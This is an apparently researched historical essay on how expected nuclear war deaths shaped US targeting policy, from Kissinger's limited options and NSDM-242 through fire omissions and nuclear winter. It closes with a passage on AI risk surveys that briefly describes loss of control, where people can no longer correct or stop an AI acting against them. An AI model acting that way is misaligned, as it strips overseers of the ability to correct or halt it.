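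Castro had urged something similar before. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Castro Urged Soviet Nuclear Attack in ’62*, he wrote to Khrushchev on October 26, 1962, that he expected an American invasion of Cuba within 24 to 72 hours. He said that the Soviet Union should never let the Americans strike first with nuclear weapons, and that an invasion would be "the moment to forever eliminate such a danger". The letter makes it more plausible that Castro would raise the idea again, but Danilevich, or whoever told him the story, may have confused the two periods. Even if Danilevich's account is right, the briefing could change only Castro's advice, since the missiles belonged to Moscow. In his account, the argument that persuaded Castro was about harm to Cuba and did not mention how many Americans would die.

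## The American search for smaller strikes, 1969–1991

Richard Nixon heard his first briefing on the SIOP on January 27, 1969, a week after he took office. The plan still had five main options, as it had under Kennedy. Burr (2005), in *To Have the Only Option That of Killing 80 Million People*, reports that in 1971 even the smallest used about 3,200 bombs and missile warheads. In the five years after the briefing, Nixon and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, pressed the Pentagon to plan smaller attacks. No other episode is better evidence that expected deaths changed American nuclear policy. But the first revised plan took effect only in 1976, and it would have killed almost as many people as the old one.

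### Nixon and the "kill results"

The Air Force has withheld key parts of the January briefing, so it is unclear what Nixon heard about deaths. A few days later, the National Security Council staff estimated in a study that American forces could kill 90 million people in the Soviet Union, 40 percent of the population, even after a Soviet first strike.

The best evidence of Nixon's dismay is a diary entry from that May by H. R. Haldeman, his chief of staff. Nixon had taken part in an exercise that probably included the SIOP options while flying back from Florida in the plane from which a president would command a nuclear war. Haldeman wrote that it was "pretty scary" and that Nixon asked many questions about the "kill results". Haldeman added: "Obviously worries about the lightly tossed about millions of deaths."

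In February 1970 Nixon publicly asked whether a president under nuclear attack should have no choice but to order the mass destruction of enemy civilians, knowing that the slaughter of Americans would follow. Kissinger's staff had written the report containing the question, and Kissinger did most of the pushing for smaller strikes. At a meeting that July, he called the SIOP the "horror strategy" and asked for a study of it, but Nixon showed little enthusiasm.

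The military resisted, much as it had under Kennedy. In 1969 the Joint Chiefs reported that the SIOP was fine and that changing it would weaken it. Kissinger, the president's national security adviser, wrote on the covering memo, "What does this mean?" Another Pentagon study found that American command centers could carry out a prepared attack but were too vulnerable to run a limited nuclear war. In March 1970 Kissinger flew to the Strategic Air Command's headquarters to learn more. Its commander reported afterwards that the briefers had deliberately avoided "certain aspects of the SIOP".

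The work began to progress in 1972, when Melvin Laird, the secretary of defense, asked the Pentagon's research chief, John Foster, to lead a review. Foster's panel proposed preparing attacks of several sizes, which a president might use to stop a war early. According to Pentagon notes published by the National Security Archive, Kissinger wanted Nixon to spend about two days on these options after the coming inauguration. In August 1973 Kissinger told colleagues that the president had still heard only a SIOP briefing three or four years earlier, which "didn't fill him with enthusiasm".

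### Horror and credibility

In his best-known remark on the subject, Kissinger said at that August meeting that having no option except killing 80 million people was "the height of immorality" (Office of the Historian, *Minutes of Verification Panel Meeting*). He probably meant Soviet deaths, since SIOP analyses from 1972 had put these at 82 million.

The remark was part of an argument about money. Kissinger was complaining about two scientists, Jerome Wiesner and Wolfgang Panofsky, who he said supported assured destruction because it "guarantees the smallest expenditure". He may have been sincere about the immorality, but he spent much more of the meeting worrying that Nixon would not act. Nixon had heard only about the SIOP, he said, and "if that's all there is, he won't do it". Kissinger feared that someone who saw this "might decide to take a run at us". He apparently meant the Soviet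 Union, whose growing power he had just mentioned.

If Kissinger was right, the scale of the plan already restrained the president from using it. Kissinger thought this restraint was dangerous, because a threat that no president would carry out might not deter a smaller Soviet attack. Elliot Richardson, then a senior State Department official, called this a "political-psychological" problem. Burr recounts that Richardson saw an imbalance between the ability to kill people and leaders' reluctance to cause or accept so many deaths.

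Officials made the same case in writing. The Office of the Historian's *Summary Report of the Inter-Agency Working Group on NSSM 169*, from June 1973, argued that once the Soviet Union could retaliate, a threat of massive attack might deter only a massive attack. In *Nuclear Policy*, Kissinger told Nixon that the idea of winning an unlimited nuclear war had become "increasingly irrational" because the Soviet Union could destroy the United States even after an American first strike.

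American deaths were central to this reasoning. The 1972 analyses assumed a Soviet first strike with both sides' forces fully ready, and estimated 123 million American deaths, one and a half times the Soviet toll. In 1977 Zbigniew Brzezinski, Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, forwarded a Defense Department report in *Secretary Brown's Response to Questions on Our Nuclear War Procedures and Doctrine*. The report gives four reasons why the working group had rejected attacks aimed at the population. Three were doubts about whether the threat would work: American forces could not kill as many people as Soviet forces could, Soviet civil defense might lower the toll, and Soviet leaders might tolerate the losses. The fourth was moral concern about killing noncombatants.

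The new policy could also help justify new weapons. James Schlesinger, who became secretary of defense in 1973, had argued in 1972 that limited strikes would require missiles accurate enough to destroy protected military targets. Kissinger told Nixon that the new policy should strengthen the case in Congress for nuclear arms programs. But Vice Admiral John Weinel of the Joint Staff thought the forces already planned for 1976 would be enough, and by 1977 the policy had not led to any purchases of new systems.

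### The objections of Lord's staff

Winston Lord, head of policy planning at the State Department, sent Kissinger a paper by several of his staff on December 3, 1973. They did not object to flexibility itself, but they warned that plans for "controlled nuclear escalation" might weaken deterrence, lead the government to rely too much on nuclear weapons, and make officials overconfident that nuclear escalation would work in many kinds of crisis. Kissinger, by then also secretary of state, wrote on it: "Good paper though I disagree with much of it."

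A simple calculation shows why overconfidence matters. Let *D* be the deaths in a full-scale war, *d* the deaths in a limited one, and *e* the chance that a limited strike leads to a full-scale war. If a president uses nuclear weapons with probability *p₀* when only the full plan exists, and with probability *p₁* when smaller options exist and he chooses one of them, the smaller options reduce expected deaths only if:

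*p₁* × [(1 − *e*)*d* + *eD*] < *p₀* × *D*

Suppose, for illustration, that *D* is 80 million, *d* is one million and *e* is 0.3. The term in brackets is then 24.7 million. The smaller options save lives on average unless they make the president more than about 3.2 times as likely to use nuclear weapons. If a limited strike were certain to escalate, any increase in the chance of use would raise the expected toll.

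Nobody knew the value of *e*. Kissinger believed that Soviet leaders would look for excuses not to escalate. William Colby, the incoming head of the CIA, replied that they might escalate through a misunderstanding. General John Meyer, who commanded the Strategic Air Command, doubted that the Soviets would see any attack of more than a few missiles as limited, especially in a crisis. A CIA study in August 1974 concluded that the Soviet Union was more likely to plan limited nuclear operations in Europe or against China than intercontinental ones. The officials who had recommended the new policy conceded that it might fail if the enemy was willing to accept any losses or had no means to pause and reconsider, but they argued that a president should at least be able to try it.

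### The 1974 directive

On January 17, 1974, Nixon signed National Security Decision Memorandum 242 (NSDM-242), which ordered a wide range of limited nuclear options while keeping the large ones. If escalation got out of control, the large attacks were now meant to keep the Soviet Union from recovering as a major power, rather than destroy its forces, people and industry wholesale.

In April, Schlesinger turned this into instructions for planners, the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Policy Guidance for the Employment of Nuclear Weapons* (1974). He divided attacks into four classes:

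| Class | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Major attack options | Massive attacks on military forces, leaders and the industry needed for recovery |
| Selected attack options | Smaller attacks on particular military targets, taken from the major options |
| Limited nuclear options | Small attacks on fixed targets, meant to persuade the enemy to stop |
| Regional nuclear options | Attacks on advancing enemy forces with weapons already in the area |

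Most of the selected options against the Soviet Union excluded targets in or near cities of at least 100,000 people. A target counted as near a city if attacking it would do moderate damage to a tenth or more of the city's residential floor space. This rule set a measurable limit on damage to housing, but not on deaths from fallout.

Schlesinger's instructions for the major attacks were much less restrictive. Damage expectancy should not normally exceed 90 percent, but he allowed exceptions. Earlier planners had treated 90 percent as a goal, so making it the normal ceiling could remove some weapons from the most heavily attacked targets. But when another weapon would add little at one target, he told planners to consider using it elsewhere, so the ceiling might not reduce the total number of weapons used unless they kept some in reserve.

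Planners also had to damage facilities making up about 70 percent of the Soviet war-supporting economy and aim at least one weapon at an industrial facility in each of the 250 most economically important urban areas. Schlesinger said he did not intend to target civilians "per se", but he recognized that the attacks could cause substantial damage to homes and people. The new minimum of 250 urban areas was not far below the 295 Soviet cities that the full force would have struck under SIOP-62.

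The first plan built under these rules, SIOP-5, took effect in early 1976. According to the Defense Department report that Brzezinski forwarded, it reduced expected Soviet deaths by only about 2 percent, before allowing for Soviet civil defense. If the starting point was the 1972 estimate of 82 million, the reduction was about 1.6 million people. The reduction was small, according to the report, because Soviet political, economic and military institutions were mostly "where the population is".

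Fred Iklé, the head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, had pointed out this problem at the August 1973 meeting, saying that attacking whatever the Soviet Union needed for recovery would not differ much from the existing attack on its cities and industry. The figures in Burr's collection are consistent with his point. In 1971 a preemptive attack on military targets outside cities would have used 3,500 weapons, and adding the urban targets would have raised the total to only 4,200. Planners could therefore have removed hundreds of weapons from military targets without sparing any city.

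The smallest attacks did not develop as the White House had hoped either. Commanders prepared limited options that could help in a local battle, but found it hard to plan strikes meant to change a Soviet leader's mind. Kissinger thought many of the options too timid and wanted ones with a decisive military effect, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Too Mild a Nuclear Option*. The exercises that NSDM-242 required did not take place until Carter's presidency. Brzezinski told Carter that the procedure for a limited nuclear operation was "not very realistic", especially since Soviet planners preferred to attack command centers at the start of a war.

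NSDM-242 gave a president more options. Without it, he might have had to choose between launching thousands of warheads and improvising a plan in a crisis. But the new options could save large numbers of people only if he chose one and the war then stopped.

### How many Americans would a limited attack kill?

Schlesinger defended the new options publicly in his annual report of March 4, 1974. *Schlesinger’s Limited Nuclear Options* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2006) recounts that he wanted choices "other than suicide or surrender" if the Soviet Union made a limited attack. His argument depended on such an attack being possible. If a Soviet strike on American missile bases would kill tens of millions of people, few presidents would regard it as limited or feel bound to respond with restraint.

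Senators on a Foreign Relations subcommittee asked him that day what he meant by an attack with relatively few civilian casualties. He said he meant 15,000, 20,000 or 25,000. According to Daugherty and colleagues, he never explained where these figures came from.

When the subcommittee recalled him in September, he presented Pentagon calculations with far higher numbers. An attack on intercontinental missile silos would kill about a million people, and an attack on bomber bases about 500,000. He stressed that the difference between limited and unlimited war was still very large, because an all-out attack would kill 95 to 100 million.

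At the Senate committee's request, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment convened a panel to check the figures. Its chairman was Jerome Wiesner, the scientist whose motives Kissinger had questioned a year earlier. The panel objected to assumptions that anyone could test, so its objections could be judged separately from Wiesner's views on the policy.

The panel pointed out that the imagined attackers had not tried very hard to destroy their targets. It asked the Pentagon to assume ground-level explosions at the silos, which would produce much more fallout. For bomber bases it suggested "pattern attacks", in which several weapons explode around a base to catch aircraft that have just taken off. The panel also doubted that people in cities would know where their shelters were, or that each shelter would hold 30 days' supplies.

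In July 1975 the Pentagon gave a new range of 3.2 to 16.3 million deaths, about two to eleven times the combined September figure of 1.5 million. Part of the increase came from adding missile submarine bases to the targets. The original estimate of 15,000 to 25,000 included injuries as well as deaths, so the gap in deaths between the first and last estimates is even larger than these figures show.

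Later government studies show how much these assumptions mattered. The Office of Technology Assessment reviewed them in 1979 and traced the differences between their results to particular choices:

| Imagined Soviet attack | Assumption | American deaths, share of population |
|---|---|---|
| Missile silos only, two 550-kiloton weapons each | Both explode in the air | 1 percent |
| Same | One in the air, one on the ground | 3 percent |
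| Missile silos only, two 3-megaton weapons each | One in the air, one on the ground | 8 percent |
| Same | Both on the ground | 10 percent |
| All strategic nuclear forces | Everyone has good fallout protection | Under 1 percent |
| Same | 90 percent of people use available shelters | 3 percent |
| Same | Existing civil defense program | 7 percent |
| Same | Essentially no civil defense | 11 percent |

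The United States had about 220 million people, so each percent of the population killed meant roughly 2.2 million deaths. An analyst could raise the estimate from about two million deaths to more than 20 million without adding any targets.

In 1986 Daugherty and colleagues estimated that an attack with almost 3,000 warheads on 1,215 nuclear targets would kill 13 to 34 million people, depending on what they assumed about the winds, the effects of blast and fire, and people's sensitivity to radiation. Even their lowest figure was close to the top of the Pentagon's revised range.

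A defender of the policy could reply that 16 million deaths were still far fewer than 100 million, and that a president would need some response short of all-out war. These are reasonable arguments for having options, but they give much less reason to expect that Soviet or American leaders would stay calm enough to use them.

The revised estimate had no visible effect on the policy. SIOP-5 took effect about six months later, and in 1977 the Joint Chiefs and Harold Brown, Carter's secretary of defense, recommended keeping NSDM-242 for the time being. No other congressional committee pursued the question in the following decade. The senators had forced the Pentagon to correct its estimate, but they had no part in writing the war plan and did not use the figures to change the budget or the law.

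### Carter and Reagan order less harm to civilians

Carter's staff studied nuclear targeting from 1977 to 1980. In *Nuclear Employment Policy*, Brzezinski (1980) told Carter that officials had finished the two main studies in 1978, discussed them in April 1979, and then asked for more work. Carter signed Presidential Directive 59 (PD-59) on July 25, 1980. According to the National Security Archive (2012), it was meant to give presidents more flexibility in planning and fighting a nuclear war.

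Carter also instructed planners to choose methods of attack that would "limit collateral damage to urban areas, general industry and population targets". Ronald Reagan included a similar requirement in National Security Decision Directive 13. Both presidents went further than Schlesinger, who had said he did not intend to target civilians but accepted that many might die.

The planners responded with studies of collateral damage, but these remain secret, and Burr considers their effect unknown. He also notes that attack options still required large numbers of weapons into the 1980s, despite presidents' efforts to scale them back. A planner could comply with the orders by choosing a smaller bomb, detonating it at a higher altitude or using a more accurate missile, and still attack the same factory in the same city.

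Some former officials give these directives more credit. The National Institute for Public Policy (2023), a research group that supports a strong nuclear force, argues that NSDM-242 set the direction that every later administration followed. Its vice president, David Trachtenberg (2022), calls it a myth that the United States deliberately targets civilians in *Mischaracterizing U.S. Nuclear Deterrence Policy*. He contends that American strategy has sought to avoid targeting cities since the mid-1970s.

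Trachtenberg is right that the official purpose of the targeting changed, and purpose matters in law and in many people's moral judgment. But the 1974 instructions still required planners to aim a weapon at industry in each of 250 Soviet urban areas, and they expected the first plan under those instructions to kill almost as many people as before.

### The cuts of 1989–1991

The war plan shrank as the Cold War ended. The usual account credits Franklin Miller, a civilian official at the Pentagon, whose review examined how planners had assigned weapons to targets. General Lee Butler, the new head of the Strategic Air Command, described the changes in April 1991. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Scratches Nuclear Targets in Soviet Bloc* reported at the time that military leaders, not civilians, had asked for the latest review. Both accounts could be partly true, since the Joint Chiefs endorsed the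 result before it went to Defense Secretary Dick Cheney for approval. The military may also have preferred to present the cuts as its own idea.

According to *The Phoenix Study*, a web page about a Strategic Air Command study of that name, Cheney ordered the number of warheads in various attack options to be drastically reduced, and the number of SIOP targets fell by 2,500. Both changes came before President George H. W. Bush announced sweeping cuts to American nuclear forces in September 1991.

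The timing is good evidence that the review mattered. Someone with authority over the plan cut it while most of the weapons were still there, so those force cuts, which came later, cannot explain the reduction. Planners had long tended to find a target for every available weapon. In 1973 Brigadier General Jasper Welch told Kissinger that the list of targets had grown as missiles began to carry several warheads each, and that it would grow further under existing policy. The Los Angeles Times reported that the number of SIOP targets had fallen only twice before in 45 years, by smaller amounts, and that planners had quickly assigned new targets to weapons added by technological advances.

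But part of the cut came from political change and had little to do with how carefully weapons had been assigned. By April 1991 planners had already dropped their targets in Eastern Europe, where Communist governments had collapsed in 1989. Bombing Polish airfields no longer served a purpose, and generals could see that without a new calculation of damage expectancy. Warmer relations with Moscow also made every other cut less risky.

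The size of the plan depends on the number of targets and the number of weapons assigned to each. Suppose a plan has 10,000 targets with an average of 1.5 weapons each, or 15,000 weapons in all. Dropping 2,500 targets cuts 3,750 weapons. Reducing the average on the remaining 7,500 targets to 1.2 cuts another 2,250. The published figure of 2,500 targets covers only the first kind of cut. Cheney's order to put fewer warheads in the attack options suggests that planners made the second kind too, but its size is not public.

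The review therefore cut the plan, but nobody can tell from the public record how much it would have cut if the Soviet bloc had remained intact. Carter and Reagan had asked for less destruction while the rivalry was intense, with no known result. By 1990 officials were examining the plan more closely and also had much less reason to fear the Soviet Union.

Expected deaths do not appear in the available accounts of Cheney's decision. Burr writes that what the planners did to reduce harm to civilians remains highly secret, and that it is unclear whether they estimated casualties at all. At first, the cuts had little effect on the forces ready for immediate use. According to the Federation of American Scientists, about 5,000 American warheads were on alert on an ordinary day from 1985 through 1991. The number fell to about 3,400 after the United States reduced its forces and took its bombers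 and older Minuteman missiles off alert.

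## Fire and nuclear winter, the deaths the official counts left out

The official death estimates were too low because they left out most of the effects of fire. Critics inside and outside the government argued from the 1950s onward that fires from large bombs would destroy far more than the blast. In 1983 a group of scientists added that smoke from burning cities could ruin harvests around the world. If higher estimates lead to more restraint, these corrections should have made war planners more restrained.

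### The missing fires

In *Whole World on Fire* (2004), Stanford historian Lynn Eden asks why American planners learned to predict blast damage very well but never systematically counted damage from mass fires, or firestorms, whose heat draws in wind from every direction. She gives the example of a 300-kiloton bomb exploding 1,500 feet above the Pentagon on a clear day. As Burr (2004) recounts in *It Is Certain There Will be Many Firestorms*, the blast would crush the Pentagon and knock down nearby buildings. Within tens of minutes, a fire would cover 40 to 65 square miles and kill everyone in it. Eden's "very conservative estimate" is that fire would double the damage from a modern nuclear weapon.

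As bombs get larger, the area exposed to fire grows faster than the area exposed to blast. In clear air, the area that receives enough heat to ignite paper or cloth grows roughly in proportion to the bomb's yield, while the area that experiences a given blast pressure grows only as the yield to the power of two-thirds. Eden's bomb has 20 times the yield of the one dropped on Hiroshima, so its ignition area is about 20 times as large, but its blast area is only about seven times as large. Official estimates relied on Hiroshima's death rates at each blast pressure, so they missed most of this extra fire.

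Citing Eden, Ellsberg writes that counting fire would have at least doubled the 600 million deaths in the Joint Chiefs' estimate. That is probably too high, because about a third of those deaths were from fallout in countries the United States did not plan to bomb, where fire would not have added deaths.

Leaving out fire also made the arsenal larger, as Eden argues in *City on Fire* (2004). In the earlier illustration of SIOP-62, two weapons fell just short of the 90 percent goal, so the planner had to add a third. If fire raises an arriving weapon's chance of destroying its target from 90 to 95 percent, two are enough:

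1 − (1 − 0.75 × 0.95)² ≈ 0.917

The same omission therefore increased the number of weapons in the plan and reduced the number of deaths that officials expected from it.

### Why planners relied on blast

Eden's explanation is that organizations settle on a way of defining their problems and then get better at solving the problems they have defined. The Air Force's doctrine of precision bombing led its analysts to study how to destroy particular structures. By the early 1950s they could predict blast damage with considerable accuracy using a system of "vulnerability numbers", which nuclear tests helped them refine. For a test in March 1953, testers made a house highly fire-resistant so that flames would not interfere with blast measurements. Knowledge of blast kept improving while knowledge of fire did not, which gave planners another reason to rely on blast.

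Some officials did know about the fires. A 1952 RAND study predicted that a five-megaton bomb would cause a firestorm as far as four miles away, and its findings reached President Truman. In 1957 Captain John Morse, an aide to the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, described a Pentagon study that found smaller weapons would be enough if planners counted all of a bomb's effects, including "bonus" effects such as fire that they habitually ignored. Morse wrote that the Pentagon had "rigorously suppressed" the study and destroyed every copy.

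Three of SIOP-62's senior critics raised the point again in 1960. Defense Secretary Gates and Kistiakowsky, the science adviser, both objected that the planners had counted only blast. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, wrote that "it is certain that there will be many firestorms". The planning staff answered in June 1961, the month in which the Joint Chiefs sent the White House their casualty figures for the plan. Its analysts wrote that firestorms "may or may not occur", and that Nagasaki had not had one. (Eden disagrees about Nagasaki, citing the physicist Theodore Postol, who compares the city's valley to a fireplace.)

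The planners had a reasonable argument for leaving fire out of targeting. Rain or a firebreak can stop a fire, and fire does little harm to a missile silo. An officer who must promise a 90 percent chance of destruction has good reason to count only the effects he is sure of. But the same caution makes an estimate of deaths misleading, because leaving out an uncertain effect lowers the estimate. The staff could have ignored fire when assigning weapons and still told the president that fires might kill many millions more.

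In 1983 the physicists Harold Brode and Richard Small told the Defense Nuclear Agency, the Pentagon's office for weapons effects, that analysts could predict fire damage as reliably as blast damage. They wrote that if the aim was to destroy a large city, "fire can only complete the job more effectively", and they did not ask for a less deadly plan. The planning staff came close to adopting their method, but in the early 1990s its deputy director, Vice Admiral Michael Colley, canceled the research. "Fire is gravy," he told Eden. Another of his reasons was that the planned attack was already "very, very devastating", according to a letter in Physics Today's *Book Review on Fire* that quotes her book.

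Peter Zimmerman of King's College London, who reviewed Eden's *Whole World on Fire* in 2005, thought she had mistaken ordinary inertia for a conspiracy. He pointed out that nobody had a reliable way to calculate mass fires until the 1980s, and argued that blast had destroyed a larger area of Hiroshima than fire. A specialist who had spent decades studying blast disagreed, writing to *Physics Today* that a recent review of the damage in Hiroshima and Nagasaki confirmed the prevalence of fire.

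Inertia is close to Eden's own explanation, so the two disagree mainly about blame. Zimmerman's point about missing methods helps excuse the planners of 1961, but it is a weaker excuse for Colley, who ended the research after Brode had developed a method.

### From smoke to famine

In 1982 the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks calculated that fires after a nuclear war would produce enormous amounts of smoke. Five other scientists, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, then estimated how much the smoke would cool the earth. Scientists announced the findings in Washington on October 31, 1983, according to Sagan's *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe* (1983). The five scientists' paper appeared in *Science* that December.

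In the process they described, the buildings, fuel and plastics in burning cities give off black soot. Hot air carries the soot upward, and sunlight warms the dark particles and lifts them higher. Soot that reaches the stratosphere is above the rain that would wash it out, so it can stay there for months or years and spread around the globe. Less sunlight reaches the ground, temperatures and rainfall decline, and crops fail.

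In the paper's main scenario, a 5,000-megaton war, land temperatures fell to about −20°C after a month and stayed below normal for 300 days. The World (2016) quotes Sagan's warning that most survivors would starve and that human extinction "would be a real possibility".

Scientists at Lawrence Livermore, one of the government's own weapons laboratories, had already reached a similar result. In August 1983 they finished an internal study of a war with about 6,300 warheads. Portside's *Investigating the Climate Impacts of Nuclear War* (2024) reports that they expected smoke to block at least 90 percent of the sunlight in the Northern Hemisphere and to cool the continents by up to 30°C. They listed many uncertainties but found their results in "qualitative accord" with those of Sagan's group. Edward Teller, the laboratory's founder, looked for ways to refute the theory but still concluded that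 nuclear winter "has not been excluded".

The biggest uncertainty was the smoke. The amount of soot that reaches the stratosphere is a product of several quantities:

area burned × fuel per square mile × share of fuel burned × soot per ton of fuel × share of soot that rises high enough

If an analyst sets each of the five factors at twice its true value, the result is 2⁵, or 32, times the true value. Some real disagreements were even larger. A Pentagon-funded study of fires outside cities found 30 times less smoke in July than the 1983 paper had assumed, and almost 300 times less in January. The study did not cover burning cities, so it could not settle the main question.

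Critics also objected that the 1983 model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air and left out the oceans, which hold heat and would moderate the cooling. The 1983 paper had acknowledged this. *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024) reviews the later research and finds that many studies predicted less drastic effects than the 1983 paper, though most still predicted significant global ones. *Nuclear Winter*, a 1986 report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, described nuclear winter as a plausible theory with "numerous uncertainties."

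Research nearly stopped after the Cold War and resumed in 2007, mostly with studies of a war between India and Pakistan:

| Study | War | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Robock, Toon and others, 2007 | India and Pakistan | 1.25°C cooling for years, 10 percent less rain and snow |
| Robock and others, 2007 | Smoke consistent with a US–Soviet war | 7 to 8°C cooling, 45 percent less rain and snow |
| Los Alamos laboratory, 2018 | India and Pakistan | Modest effects, no nuclear winter |
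| Livermore laboratory, 2020 | India and Pakistan | More cooling than Los Alamos found, but shorter-lived than in an earlier study |

An earlier study had predicted up to 1.6°C of cooling. The Los Alamos team simulated the same war with the same climate models and got a different result. Scouras and colleagues trace the difference mainly to how much fuel the analysts assumed and whether they expected a firestorm. The planning staff and its critics had argued about the same assumptions in 1961.

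In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues extended the calculation to food supplies. Burr cites their estimate of five billion deaths for their largest scenario, a war between the United States and Russia. Those two countries have fewer than 500 million inhabitants, so at least nine-tenths of the deaths would be in other countries. Gerard Smith had raised the problem of deaths in neutral countries in 1958, though only from fallout. But Xia's team assumed a quantity of soot, and their estimate is only as reliable as that assumption. If the Los Alamos scientists are right about how little soot rises, a given war would cause far fewer deaths from hunger.

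### The Pentagon's answer

Congress required the Defense Department to explain what the new findings meant for its weapons and strategy. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger replied in March 1985 with *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate* (Weinberger, 1985). He accepted that smoke could cool the earth but said that nobody could yet predict by how much. He quoted a National Academy of Sciences study that had found "a clear possibility" of severe effects across much of the northern temperate zone.

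Weinberger concluded that existing policy was sound. He wrote that the findings only strengthened the need to prevent nuclear war, and that the administration was already doing so through deterrence, arms talks and the Strategic Defense Initiative, its plan to shoot down missiles. He noted that the United States had cut its number of weapons by about 30 percent over some 20 years, and their total explosive power by nearly a factor of four. By his own account, these policies began before anyone was studying nuclear winter.

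He also argued that scientists who assumed attacks on cities had misunderstood American strategy, which "consciously does not target population". The attacker's intent matters morally, but it doesn't change how much smoke a burning factory district produces. According to the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War*, the outline for Reagan's 1982 briefing on the war plan listed economic and industrial sites among the main targets.

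Weinberger had a better argument for waiting before changing the details of an attack. Exploding bombs closer to the ground might start fewer fires but would produce more fallout. Without better estimates of the cooling, planners could not tell which choice would kill fewer people.

That summer a consulting firm, Palomar, gave the Defense Nuclear Agency a 73-page report. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter*, the firm found that planners did not consider how much smoke and dust each target would create. It thought that fear of nuclear winter might discourage a first strike. But it warned that a sudden attack on the enemy's command centers could become more attractive, because it would need far fewer warheads and raise less smoke than an attack on missile forces. The estimate could therefore encourage a smaller attack without making war less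 likely, which was also the weakness of Kaysen's plan in 1961.

The government continued to study the subject. According to the National Security Archive, a 1988 interagency study projected "severe disruption" of food production, processing and distribution.

### Reagan, the film and the briefing

Within six weeks, Reagan saw a fictional nuclear war and heard about the real war plan. On October 10, 1983, at Camp David, he watched *The Day After*, a television film in which Soviet missiles destroy Lawrence, Kansas. In his *Diary Entry* (1983) for that day, he called it "very effective" and wrote that it "left me greatly depressed". He concluded that the country had to do "all we can to have a deterrent" and to make sure there was never a nuclear war.

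On November 18 Weinberger and General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, briefed Reagan on the complete plan for responding to a nuclear attack. In his diary Reagan called the briefing "a most sobering experience". In the same entry he dismissed the film as "anti-nuke" propaganda and wrote that the administration would "take it over" and say it showed why existing policy had to continue. About 100 million Americans watched the film on ABC two days later.

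The film seems to have upset Reagan more than the briefing did, judging by his wording. He mentions no death toll in either diary entry, so we can't tell from them how he would have reacted to a number alone. He already knew before both experiences that nuclear war would be a disaster. He had received a briefing on the war plan in 1982, and in April of that year he had said that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Protracted Nuclear War* reports.

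His November 18 entry also contains a more conciliatory idea, that Soviet leaders were so "paranoid about being attacked" that the United States ought to tell them it did not intend to attack. He connected this idea with a conversation with Secretary of State George Shultz about opening channels to Moscow, not with the film or the briefing. Three weeks later, after a briefing on Soviet plans for a long nuclear war, Reagan wished that "some of our pacifist loud talkers" could see the information.

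He later recalled that some people in the Pentagon had thought in terms of "fighting and winning a nuclear war", a remark Wittner quotes in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*. The 1983 diary entries do not contain that criticism.

Reagan took nuclear winter seriously in public. In an interview on February 11, 1985, included in a Retro Report documentary, he said that many reputable scientists thought a nuclear war would "wipe out the Earth as we know it". He also used the theory to justify the Strategic Defense Initiative. Sagan used it to argue for deep cuts that would bring total stockpiles below a threshold he put at 500 to 2,000 warheads.

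### What Gorbachev believed

The evidence about Mikhail Gorbachev is weaker and comes from later recollections. The physicist Frank von Hippel says in the same documentary that Gorbachev "certainly has testified" that nuclear winter increased his concern about nuclear war and the arms race. This secondhand account does not connect the theory to any particular decision.

Soviet officials publicly accepted nuclear winter in the 1980s and used it to argue against American plans for limited war. Weinberger called this propaganda and said Soviet scientists had done little original work. He was judging mainly by published research and could not have known of the secret studies that Tsygichko later described. A CIA study from December 1984, reproduced in The Black Vault's *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter, December 1984*, was more cautious. The agency knew what Soviet leaders said in public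 but not what they privately believed.

Reagan and Gorbachev signed a treaty eliminating a class of nuclear missiles in 1987, and both countries later made much larger cuts. Scouras and colleagues find no definitive evidence that the prospect of nuclear winter significantly affected these reductions. Political changes in the Soviet Union and the end of the Cold War gave both governments strong reasons to cut their forces anyway.

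### Whether any war plan changed

No public record shows that a government has rewritten a war plan because of mass fires or nuclear winter. Scouras and colleagues concluded in 2024 that it was unclear whether the theory of nuclear winter had changed American or Soviet policy. They also found no visible official interest among other nuclear powers, including India and Pakistan, in the recent studies.

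Secrecy prevents a firmer answer. Burr notes that the Pentagon apparently took a more favorable interest in mass fires in the late 1990s, but the details remain classified. In 2013 the Obama administration began applying the law of war's protections for civilians to nuclear targeting. That could have reduced the number of fires the war plan would cause, but the reason for the change was legal, and it is unclear whether anyone estimated the deaths.

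Governments have instead asked for more research. Congress ordered a new study of nuclear winter in its defense legislation for 2021, and the National Academies published it in 2025. The United Nations has also created an independent scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war. Neither the National Academies nor the UN panel has authority over war plans.

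## How the risk of AI catastrophe is put into numbers

War planners estimated how many people would die in a nuclear war but seldom said how likely the war was. People who estimate the danger from AI usually give the probability of a disaster rather than a death toll, and many of them call this probability "p(doom)". According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some use the term for human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests.

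### Surveys of researchers

The most quoted figure is a median of 5 percent, from a 2023 survey in which the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that 1,321 people answered and that the middle 90 percent of their answers ran from 0 to 70 percent. A minority of very high answers pulled the mean up to 16.2 percent, so a writer can quote either 5 or 16 percent from the same survey.

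AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers to take the survey, and 2,778 answered at least part of it. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, read the questions and declined. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that many of them take an "AI-doomer" perspective. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, from October 2025, defends the survey and notes that four wordings of the question produced similar medians. That weakens the complaint about wording, but if many researchers like Dietterich declined, the median could still be too high.

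The result can depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the organizers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience almost the same question. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40 to 60 percent range. These people had chosen to attend, the question added a remark about AI being "unimpeded", and AI had advanced a great deal since 2023.

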